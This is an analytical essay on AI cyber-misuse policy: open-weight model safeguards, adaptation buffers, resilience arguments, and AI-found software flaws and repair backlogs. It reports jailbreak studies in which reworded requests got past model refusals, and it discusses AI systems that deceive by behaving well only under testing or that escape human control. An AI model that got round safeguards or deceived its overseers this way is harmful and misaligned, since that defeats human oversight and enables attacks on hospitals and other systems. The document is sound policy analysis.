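The premise about safeguards is much stronger for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor its users or ban them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused when CAISI asked it to build working attacks without saying they were malicious. CAISI regards these results as a lower bound on how easily the model can be misused, because it only varied its prompts and did not remove the model's trained refusals.

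Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of Z.ai's next model between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the contrast is plausible. It also counts against the simplest form of the diffusion argument, because some safeguards on closed models stop some attackers. Other attackers have got through, such as the criminals in earlier cases who reworded their requests as authorised security tests.

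Safeguards also hinder defenders. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the AI platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after US frontier models refused to help. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, presents its open releases as a "shield" for defenders.

The open-weight models that come closest to the frontier in most of these tests are Chinese, so American state laws have little influence on their release. The European Commission can keep a model off the market, but that power doesn't affect copies that attackers have already downloaded. Even the voluntary US review of frontier models doesn't cover open-weight ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open-weight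 models.

But only a few companies make open-weight models this capable, and each chooses whether to publish. The measurements above come from a period when Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek published the weights of their best models. If the Chinese government told its companies to stop, or if they decided they could earn more by keeping their models closed, the lag could grow a lot without any change in the cost of training.

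### The adaptation buffer

Toner accepts that access will spread and focuses on how to use the adaptation buffer, the time between when a capability first appears and when it becomes widely available. During that time, defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much a buffer is worth. Suppose that a closed model gains a new hacking capability, and that open-weight models match it eight months later, about the lag that CAISI found for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Defenders start work on the day the closed model appears. Each month they protect another 5% of the country's vulnerable systems. When everyone gets the capability, they have protected

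8 × 5% = 40% of systems

The remaining 60% will take another 12 months. Some systems get protection soon after the capability spreads and others wait the full year, so on average a system spends 3.6 months exposed (60% of systems, with an average wait of six months each). The figures change quickly with the length of the lag and the pace of the defenders:

| Lag | Systems protected each month | Protected when access becomes general | Further months to full coverage | Average exposure per system |
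|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5% | 20% | 16 | 6.4 months |
| 8 months | 5% | 40% | 12 | 3.6 months |
| 12 months | 5% | 60% | 8 | 1.6 months |
| 8 months | 10% | 80% | 2 | 0.2 months |

Extending the delay from eight to twelve months cuts the average exposure by more than half, while doubling the defenders' pace cuts it by about 94%. If defenders do nothing during the delay, extending it only postpones the damage.

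Toner proposes two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is limited nonproliferation, such as leading companies' current practice of keeping their newest models private. The other is better forecasting, because defenders who see a capability coming can start work before any model has it. In the example, a warning three months early would raise the protected share from 40% to 55%, and a start three months late would lower it to 25%. For this reason, she finds it useful that companies test how much their models help people make biological weapons.

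The assumption of a steady 5% a month is optimistic. Well-run banks will probably fix their systems first, while a small hospital with old equipment may take years, and attackers can look for the systems that are still unfixed. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, is quoted in The Next Web as saying that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Buffers also overlap. Full coverage takes 20 months in the example, and by then several newer models will have appeared, some of which may defeat the newly installed defences.

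Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyber attacks by itself, gave selected defenders a head start. It lasted about five months, until GLM-5.3 arrived with comparable abilities, according to Fasano and colleagues. At the pace in the example, defenders could protect a quarter of systems in that time.

Toner accepts that the buffers may be too short. New techniques might suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking, leaving no buffer at all. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive together, she writes, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". She still prefers using the buffers to trying to restrict capabilities indefinitely, which she expects to fail and to require ever more intrusive surveillance.

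### Whether nonproliferation creates a single point of failure

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the researchers behind STABL, go further than Toner in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They want resilience to be the main approach to catastrophic risks and argue that nonproliferation creates a single point of failure. A government that relies on containing a capability can lose its protection all at once if someone leaks a model's weights or a rival trains an equivalent, and hospitals and banks will have had little reason to prepare. Limits on who may build models also concentrate the market, so more products depend on the same few models and share their flaws.

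This is a good objection to relying on nonproliferation instead of other defences, but a weaker one to controls that a government combines with them. A leak of one model's weights doesn't give attackers the next model, and a company with a closed model can combine filters, monitoring and bans so that an attacker has to get past several of them. Ordinary defences can also have single points of failure, such as the reused password that gave access to one victim's gateway, servers and backups.

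One argument in their essay, that organisations take up new technology slowly, is also a problem for supporters of resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the nearly 40 years between Edison's first central power station and the appearance of electricity's benefits in productivity statistics, and they predict that AI's economic effects will be gradual too. Hospitals and water companies would have to adopt new defences through the same slow process, and a few months' warning would help them less than it would help a small criminal gang.

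### Chips as a bottleneck

Supporters of controls can reply that AI depends on a physical product that governments can restrict. The clusters that train frontier models may contain hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, which are much harder to copy or hide than software. The comparison with nuclear weapons supports their case. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* emphasises that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, but accepts that it was partly enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium.

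The supply of chips is also very uneven. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. US chip companies have argued that China would fill any order they had to refuse, but in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Toner agreed with the interviewer that China couldn't make the chips for one such deal with the United Arab Emirates. The strongest open-weight developers are Chinese, so a shortage of chips in China could lengthen the lag for everyone who waits for their models.

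Controls on chips do much less after a developer publishes a model. Anyone who buys a few chips can run it, and most criminals could probably afford to rent them, given AISI's price of $46 for a long simulated attack. Toner thinks export controls are useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but far more realistic for limiting how many organisations can train at the frontier. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that as open-weight models mature, people's ability to protect the systems they use will matter more than adversaries' access to computing power.

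Another argument for controls is that the leading developers' newest models may remain the most dangerous. The 2026 tests of Kimi K3 support this, since in July only the closed models could reliably turn browser flaws into complete attacks. Rules for a few companies would then cover the worst new capabilities during the months when nobody else had them, and the arithmetic above suggests that even four months can be valuable. However, an older model that can shut down a hospital stays just as dangerous after a better model comes out, unless someone improves the hospital's defences. Toner expects that defenders will in some cases be able to use the better model to do this, as one part of using the buffer well.

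Toner limits her argument to people who misuse AI, and the case for controls on developers is stronger when the danger is the AI system itself. A system capable of escaping human control would probably appear first inside a leading company, where it could cause harm before any other developer had matched it. Society might then have no time to adapt, but a rule on how that company tests and contains its models would apply from the start. Toner is much less confident that people could adapt to machines more capable than themselves, because they have never done so.

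## The argument that resilience helps whatever AI turns out to be

People who expect AI systems to escape human control tend to want strict limits on AI developers, and people who think this very unlikely tend to oppose such limits. Governments have to act before anyone knows who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, proposes a way to choose policies without settling the disagreement first.

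They take a side themselves. They expect AI to be as important as electricity or the internet, but also to spread over decades and stay under human control, and "normal" is their word for this. On the opposing view, companies may soon build a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people, which might act against them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Experts disagree about AI's dangers because they hold different worldviews, and new evidence probably won't bring them together soon.
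2. Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to settle the matter.
3. Governments should therefore prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.
4. Governments should also avoid limits on freedom that reasonable people can reject.
5. Paying for defences meets both conditions better than licensing developers or banning the release of models.

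The second premise rules out the usual method for deciding under uncertainty, which is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability. A 10% chance of losing £1 trillion then counts the same as a certain loss of £100 billion. Car insurers can do this because they have records of many accidents, and poker players can because the rules fix the odds. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI catastrophes have neither records nor fixed odds to work from, so forecasters' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. If a second forecaster puts the chance at 0.01%, the expected loss drops to £100 million, so a government could justify almost any policy by choosing its forecaster.

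Compromising between the two doesn't work either, because some policies reduce one danger and worsen the other. If only a few companies have powerful AI, governments can watch them more easily, but those companies also gain power over everyone else. Releasing models openly spreads that power, but it would also spread a model that nobody could control.

Narayanan and Kapoor support the premise about freedom by pointing to the 2024 fight over California's AI safety bill. Some opponents were companies protecting their own interests, but in Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, others objected because the bill's supporters had given no reason that would convince someone who didn't already share their fears.

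### The four groups of measures

Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups. They call the first three "no regret", meaning that these policies help whichever view of AI is right.

| Group | Examples | Who has to act | If AI becomes superintelligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | Mostly governments | Still helps |
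| Building the capacity to respond | Research on AI risks, technical experts in government, transparency rules for developers | Governments, researchers, AI developers | Still helps |
| Defences for any future | Early warning systems, help for defenders who adopt AI, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Governments, defenders, AI companies | Still helps |
| Defences for a future with normal AI | Competition between developers, open model releases, several regulators instead of one | Governments and AI developers | Could make the system harder to control |

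The second and third groups contain duties on AI developers that look a lot like those in the laws California and New York have passed. So the argument counts against licensing and release bans, but it gives a government no reason to repeal a disclosure law.

People on both sides have agreed on many such policies. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) is a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly surpasses people. All five wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to check AI systems, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. This is good evidence that some policies appeal to people with very different expectations. However, most of the measures concern AI companies, and much less of the statement is about hospitals or water systems.

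Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing the fourth group cautiously, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. A government could reverse its competition policy or change the number of regulators. It could also stop further open releases, but it can't recall models that people have already downloaded. Open releases therefore fit the argument worst of any part of the programme.

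"No regret" is also a stronger claim than the third premise requires. Suppose a programme to teach people about AI costs £10 million, and saves £30 million in one future and £2 million in the other. In the second future it would do no harm, but it would cost more than it saved, and the money could have bought better logins for a hospital. A government that takes the term seriously has to compare costs, which the essay doesn't give.

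### Anticipation and resilience before AI

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a similar argument about technology in general in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, in which a central authority predicts dangers and prevents them, with resilience, in which people cope with dangers as they appear and learn from them. Anticipation can waste resources on dangers that never arrive, and it can block new products that would have made people safer. Resilience relies on general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and spare capacity, which people can use to deal with whatever happens.

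Wildavsky still thought anticipation made sense when people could predict a danger well and knew what to do about it. Measles, which children can be vaccinated against, meets both conditions. Few dangers from AI meet them as clearly, so his argument favours resilience. But he also assumed that societies would survive their mistakes and learn from them.

The legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens later divided the ways of governing a new technology into four. With an AI agent that finds flaws in software, for example, a regulator using risk analysis would estimate the harm before release and set limits to match. Under precaution, the regulator would hold the agent back while serious doubts remained. Liability would make whoever caused a loss pay for it afterwards. Resilience also deals with harm that has happened, by making sure a hospital can keep treating patients after an attack.

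Narayanan and Kapoor report that Marchant and Stevens thought the first two approaches suited AI poorly because people can't reliably identify its risks before using it. Liability suits AI better, but victims may struggle to prove what caused their loss, and the fear of lawsuits can discourage useful products. Narayanan and Kapoor note that resilience also requires work before harm occurs. For example, a hospital has to back up its records before it loses them.

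Because of this timing, resilience spending also relies partly on prediction. A health department that stockpiles one antiviral drug instead of another is relying on a forecast, and it wastes money if a different kind of virus appears. Spending on spare beds and trained staff depends less on a forecast. So resilience spending keeps the advantage Wildavsky saw in it only to the extent that it pays for things with many uses.

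### The exchange with Derek Thompson

In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson set out the opposing worry in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026). He calls Narayanan and Kapoor's essay one of the best he has read about AI, and agrees that AI's economic effects have looked normal so far, with US unemployment still below 5%. But he asks what happens if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong. He cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who gave a 60% chance that by 2028 AI would reach recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds a better one. Cars changed the world, Thompson writes, but "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". He concludes that AI is abnormal, and suggests that an abnormal technology could require governments to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

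In their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call such measures "extraordinary" and give three marks by which to recognise them:

- They restrict an activity because of harm that people expect, rather than harm that has happened, especially when a less restrictive alternative exists.
- They burden people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal misuses.
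- They bypass the normal democratic process, for instance through emergency powers.

The more of the three marks a policy has, the stronger the justification it needs. Kapoor and Narayanan don't object to every policy with a mark. They think voluntary tests before a model's release could give defenders useful time, and they call export controls on chips a modest intervention.

Their main precedent is encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. The US government feared that criminals would use it to hide from the police. It restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that products include a secret way in for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

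Kapoor and Narayanan contrast controls on AI with the system against the spread of nuclear weapons, which governments built once and then maintained at great cost. They argue that AI controls would need extending with every advance, and later to other technologies that have both good and bad uses. They ask whether supporters of such controls would stop at restricting open-weight models, at requiring approval for each release, or at limiting researchers' travel.

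The encryption case shows that officials can exaggerate a danger and nearly suppress something valuable, but it is only one case. Encryption also mainly protects the people who use it, which is less true of a model that can break into computers. Kapoor and Narayanan also mention a precedent on the other side, when Americans accepted much wider FBI surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite. Their question about where to stop is fair, but it applies to their own proposals too. Tracking access to dangerous biological materials, for example, also requires deciding which materials to track and who may see the records.

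### Resilience as a way to keep AI's benefits

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), published by the US research organisation RAND, should appeal to governments that care more about economic growth than about catastrophe. Jackson argues that countries should aim for the largest benefit from AI after subtracting the losses from accidents, crime and disruption. He expects accidents to be routine. He bases this on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems with tightly linked parts, because nobody can foresee every way small failures combine.

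Jackson describes four futures, ranging from occasional small incidents to damage far greater than AI's benefits. In his comparison of two countries, a more resilient one that gets advanced AI later and suffers 5% lower costs from incidents can end up ahead of one that gets it first.

A short calculation shows when. Let B be the yearly benefit of AI, C the leader's yearly cost from incidents, and T the number of years by which the second country starts late. It catches up after t years, when

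**(B − C) × t = (B − 0.95C) × (t − T)**

which gives

**t = T × (B − 0.95C) ÷ 0.05C**

Suppose B is £100 billion and the second country starts two years late. If incidents cost the leader £90 billion a year, the second country catches up after about six and a half years. If they cost £20 billion a year, catching up takes 162 years, so the 5% advantage is almost worthless. If they cost £103 billion a year, the leader loses £3 billion a year while the second country gains about £2 billion.

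On these assumptions, resilience matters most when AI's costs are close to its benefits. Once incidents cost the leader more than about £105 billion, both countries lose money, although the resilient one loses less. The 5% figure is Jackson's illustration, not a measurement, and the calculation leaves out the cost of resilience. If incidents cost £90 billion, a country that spends more than £4.5 billion a year on resilience loses the whole advantage.

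Jackson supports the no-regret argument by giving governments a reason to invest in resilience that doesn't depend on fear of superintelligence. But even the worst future he considers does not include human extinction, so all of his futures have survivors who could benefit from preparation.

### Threats that allow a second try

Imagine two threats. The first causes a hundred failures, and each of them teaches defenders something. The first failure costs £10 million, and every later one costs 5% less than the one before. The total is

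£10 million × (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) ÷ 0.05 ≈ £199 million

Without any learning it would be £1 billion. By the hundredth failure, the cost has fallen to about £62,000.

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to the next, were a somewhat similar threat. Kapoor and Narayanan recount that worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and that for a time 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites. Software companies responded by testing their products automatically, fixing them faster and paying people who reported flaws. The internet survived, though Kapoor and Narayanan accept that earlier government action might have prevented some of the harm.

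The second threat has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that nobody survives, so nobody could learn from the first disaster and handle another one better. People also learn very little from quiet years. A society facing this threat has a 61% chance of getting through 50 years unharmed, and its record would then look just like that of a society in no danger. Over a century, the chance of disaster is 63%.

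Recovery and learning, which Wildavsky valued most, are useless against the second threat because nobody would survive the disaster. Measures that prevent it can still work, and some of them, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, count as resilience. But the government has to get these measures right without practice, and the same is true of rules for AI developers. The second threat is therefore a reason to act early and use several independent measures, but it doesn't determine how much of the effort should go into regulation.

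Most real threats fall between these two. A terrible pandemic would leave survivors who could prepare for the next one, but most people would still want to prevent the first.

The main critics of Narayanan and Kapoor think AI itself may be the second kind of threat. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the writer Scott Alexander and other members of the team behind *AI 2027* want to prepare for a world that gets "exactly one chance to handle the biggest risk of all". They add that AI-assisted defences could fail along with everything else, because if the attacker's and the defender's AI systems both pursue aims that nobody intended, "then there is no defense". They compare ordinary security measures to a good password, which stops most criminals but not a determined intelligence service. They would rather make sure the AI isn't hostile to begin with, and developers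 have to do much of that work.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect small failures to come first. They argue that companies won't give a system important decisions until it has done well at less important ones. A robot that steals paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would be switched off and redesigned. They regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem and expect that better AI will also help people detect it.

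AI Futures Project doubts that companies are this careful, and cites the day in 2025 when Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, started calling itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. Deception is a more serious problem, because a system that behaves well only while people are testing it would pass all the small tests. In the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that AI systems will often continue to have unintended aims that tests don't detect. They conclude that people should build controls that work anyway, but their critics expect such controls to fail as AI becomes more capable than people. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the failures people survive and learn from will resemble a fatal one.

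### Whether resilience restricts people less

In their reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan write that resilience doesn't impose costs on AI companies. That holds for public spending on hospital security, but not for the transparency rules and reporting duties in their second and third groups. Resilience also imposes costs on people outside those companies.

People have to pay taxes whatever they believe about AI, so public spending that makes sense only if one view of AI is right is harder to justify to taxpayers who reject that view. Spending on a hospital's defences is easy to justify to them because those defences also protect patients against criminals who don't use AI.

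Some defences also require surveillance. Early warning systems need data about what people are doing, and suppliers have to ask customers who they are in order to screen them. Kapoor and Narayanan predict that governments trying to contain AI capabilities would have to watch people more and more closely. Tracking dangerous materials involves watching fewer people, at least while the list of materials stays short, but biologists might resent the paperwork more than they would resent limits on chatbots.

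Duties on third parties are the most awkward case, because they share two of Kapoor and Narayanan's marks of extraordinary measures. A law that makes DNA suppliers screen every order acts on expected harm, and it burdens companies that have attacked nobody. Kapoor and Narayanan support better screening anyway. They can fairly answer that screening still lets legitimate customers buy, while a ban on a model takes it away from everyone. But that difference is one of degree, and a government would have to measure case by case how much each policy restricts people. A light duty on a few AI developers could easily restrict people less than a heavy duty on thousands of hospitals.

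AI Futures Project also questions the principle itself. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to stop AI from entrenching discrimination, and AI Futures Project challenges them to show that this aim meets their own standard, since people disagree about it too. Few policies would pass if everyone with a reasonable objection could veto them. The principle is more useful for ranking policies, and funding for defences will usually rank above licensing.

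### Critics of the "normal technology" premise

AI Futures Project rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between "speculative" risks and others. They call a risk speculative when it may really be zero and further research could show this. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor count a catastrophe caused by AI with unintended aims as speculative, but not nuclear war. AI Futures Project replies that forecasters can't agree about nuclear war either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. AI Futures Project also points out that in early 2020 some people dismissed the danger of a Covid pandemic because nobody had yet proved that the virus would spread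 widely outside China.

This is a strong objection to ignoring speculative risks but a weaker one to the no-regret argument, which is that governments should choose policies that do no harm even if the pessimists are right.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects nearly all of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning and warns that a single failure might be catastrophic, but it accepts that their conclusions about resilience "can survive this". One reason it gives is that AI could help people make biological weapons even if no system escapes control. Bernardi and colleagues also argue for resilience, though they expect AI to approach and exceed human abilities. The internet scholar Ethan Zuckerman, who is sympathetic to Narayanan and Kapoor, worries in *Prospect* that "normal" wrongly implies that people understand how AI behaves. If he is right, defences that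 work whatever a system does become more valuable.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, decline to answer Alexander point by point because they think the two sides mostly fail to address each other's arguments. They restate their view as a claim about causes, arguing that AI does good or harm when people use it, so people have many chances to shape the result, and that a system can't remove limits in the outside world by improving its own design. In a footnote, they accept that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

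They conceded more in the Asterisk statement, agreeing that their view would have failed if, within a decade, companies built and deployed AI that could do virtually everything the best people can do, but faster and more cheaply. All five authors also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. That forecast has held up badly. *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that in 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in geometry.

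By November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor had made self-improvement a research topic at STABL, their new organisation. Kapoor and colleagues have had AI agents try open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. The researchers plan to repeat the test regularly with better models. If the agents start to succeed, governments would have good reason to stop encouraging open releases, because open releases can't be undone.

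## Cyber security: whether defenders can keep up

Attackers and defenders already use the same AI models to search software for flaws, so cyber security offers better evidence than most fields on whether resilience can work. The evidence bears on the offence-defence balance, which *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) describes as the relative ease of attacking and defending.

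One older definition treats the balance between attack and defence as a fixed ratio. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, the ratio is 3:1, and it should stay at 3:1 when both sides double their spending. Garfinkel and Dafoe think this is often wrong. A wall along half of a country's border gives little protection, because an invader can go round the end. A wall along the whole border gives far more than twice as much protection, so the defender may gain when both budgets double.

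Researchers also use the term for the damage attacks do, or for how tempting it is to attack. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that working out which side is ahead is probably not very useful, since the aim is to move the balance toward defence either way.

### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to software. Suppose a program contains N flaws, and that attackers find A of them at random while defenders find D. Attackers can only use the flaws that defenders have missed, so on average they end up with

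**S = A × (N − D) ÷ N**

If a program has ten flaws, attackers get 1.6 usable flaws on average when each side finds two, and 2.5 when each side finds five. They get 1.6 again when each side finds eight, and none when both find all ten. More searching by both sides therefore helps attackers at first, because the two sides tend to find different flaws, but later helps defenders, because they miss fewer flaws.

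AI tools lead both attackers and defenders to search more for flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought in 2019 that the short-term effect was ambiguous. The tools might raise the amount of searching into the range where attackers gain, but they might also lead both sides to the same flaws, which would favour defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected defenders to win in the long run if defenders could find most of their own flaws faster than they introduced new ones.

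The formula assumes that defenders deal with every flaw they find. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which is about organisations with outdated security, points out that results like this depend on companies actually investing in defence. A small extension of the formula shows how much depends on it. If defenders repair only a fraction r of the flaws they find, attackers get A × (N − rD) ÷ N:

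| Flaws each side finds, out of ten | Usable by attackers if defenders repair all they find | If they repair half | If they repair a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |

Unless defenders repair more than half of the vulnerabilities they find, extra searching by both sides always helps the attackers. Some of the evidence from 2026 gives a rough idea of the fraction they actually repair.

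### What each side has in its favour

A software company can read all of its own code, including the parts it never publishes. It can catch many flaws by testing a program before release, and one repair can protect every customer who installs it. The law also favors defenders, and they can share what they find openly.

Attackers need only one way in, and they lose almost nothing when an attempt fails. Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026), in *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, a defence doctrine from Estonia, emphasise that defenders can't tolerate the same error rate. If an AI tool wrongly classifies a hospital's network as compromised and disconnects it, the tool causes the kind of disruption an attacker would want. Officials also have to justify many defensive actions, such as taking a public service offline, because these are acts of public authority.

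Defenders also have less time to respond to newly announced flaws than they used to. According to industry figures cited by Raieste and colleagues, the average time between a widely exploited flaw's announcement and its use in attacks fell from about two months in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. Most of that fall happened before AI models were good at exploiting flaws.

These advantages vary with the type of system. A browser company can test a repair and send it to users within days. A hospital scanner or water pump controller may run for decades on software that its owner can't change, and much of government and banking also depends on old systems. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* therefore separates the systems a state can re-engineer from those it can only contain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that even AI developed for defence may speed up attacks.

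### From discovery to installation

wolfSSL is an open-source library, meaning a piece of free, publicly readable code that other programs build on. Billions of devices use it to check that a website is genuine. In 2026 an AI model found a flaw in it that would have let a criminal run a convincing fake of a bank's site. A flaw like this has to go through four stages before a bank's customers are safe:

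1. Someone, or some AI system, discovers it.
2. A person confirms that it is real and judges how serious it is.
3. The people who maintain the library write a repair, test it and publish it.
4. Every manufacturer that uses the library adds the new version to its products, and the owners install the update.

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. If models find 100 flaws a month in a library whose maintainers can repair 20, the backlog grows by 80 a month. Finding 1,000 a month would not increase the number of repairs, and the maintainers would lose time reading the extra reports.

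A faster third stage doesn't help much either if the fourth, installing the repair, is slow, because publishing a repair alerts attackers to the flaw. Suppose attackers need five days to start exploiting the flaw, and every 30 days half of the hospitals that still need the repair install it. When the attacks begin, 89% of hospitals are still exposed. If half install it every three days instead, 31% are.

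### How fast AI can write a repair

The AI Cyber Challenge, which the US research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H ran from 2023 to 2025, tested the first three stages under controlled conditions. Seven of the 42 teams in the previous round reached the final. Their systems worked for about 143 hours without human help, and each had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language-model credits. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, including some that matter to healthcare. They based most of these on past flaws but wrote them afresh so that the AI models could not have memorised the answers.

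A repair earned up to six points and proof of a flaw up to two. Last-minute submissions earned half the points. A repair had to keep the program working and withstand every team's proofs, so it was hard to score with one that blocked only a single example of the flaw.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams' systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. On average they submitted a repair in 45 minutes. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and repaired 11. All 11 were in Java programs, CyberScoop reported, and the systems repaired none of the six in C, an older language used for a great deal of infrastructure software.

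DARPA puts the average cost of a successful task at $152, but a task could be as small as judging whether a warning was correct. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives a total cost of $359,000, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that the systems repaired. This second figure is higher partly because seven teams were working on the same programs. Both figures are small compared with the cost of one successful ransom.

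For comparison, Semiconductor Engineering's *AIxCC 2025* gives a median of 35 days for organisations to repair critical flaws in web applications, and an average of 252 days for flaws of all kinds. The contest's 45 minutes ended when a system submitted its repair. Outside the contest, a maintainer then has to review and publish the repair, and users have to install it. The organisers had also prepared test programs for every scored project, but the neglected software that most needs repair often has none. So the contest shows that AI can cut most of the time needed to write a repair, at least for some kinds of code, but it didn't test the slower work that follows.

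### Project Glasswing and the maintainers' backlog

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. This defender-first access let the partners start work during the adaptation buffer. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within about a month the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of fixes.

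These partners are mostly large companies that maintain their own products. Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, and repairs there were much slower. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design repairs. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to repair on average, but this presumably leaves out the many flaws that nobody had repaired yet.

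A low count was to be expected at that point, since maintainers customarily get 90 days before anyone publishes the details. Five months later that explanation no longer covered most of the gap. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of findings by all its models in open-source software:

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
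| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had repaired about 12% of the flaws reported to them, which is closer to the right-hand column of the earlier table than to the others. The true share may be somewhat higher, because 3,225 of the reports were sent without an outside check and some of those are probably wrong. Review is also a bottleneck, since reviewers had reached only a sixth of the possible flaws. The list counts a repair once a maintainer has published it, and Anthropic makes no claim about how many people have installed it.

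Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the project's figures at nearly five months. Between then and November, the models flagged 11,813 more possible flaws, while the number of repairs on the dashboard rose by 208, from 421 to 629.

Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, and doubts some of Anthropic's claims. Among the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that severe. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five findings, one of which was a real vulnerability. In 18 cases, someone had repaired the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Garrity also found that Anthropic's detailed list showed 202 repairs when its dashboard showed 421.

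In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier also finds the data odd, objects that Anthropic withholds the details, and rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. Anthropic has a fair reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, but outsiders therefore cannot check much of the success it reports. If the critics are right, the models have found fewer dangerous flaws than the headline numbers suggest. The backlog would be no easier to clear, because a maintainer has to read an exaggerated report before rejecting it.

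The delay is also dangerous because a long list of confirmed but unrepaired flaws is valuable to a thief, and an attacker with a similar model might find any of those flaws independently. Defender-first access gave the partners several useful months, but it protects a small hospital only after the hospital's suppliers have fixed the flaws and someone at the hospital has installed the fixes.

### Organisations that repair their own code

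Repairs go faster when the people who find a flaw also control the software. Anthropic says companies used a publicly available Claude model to repair over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and attributes the speed mainly to the companies fixing their own code.

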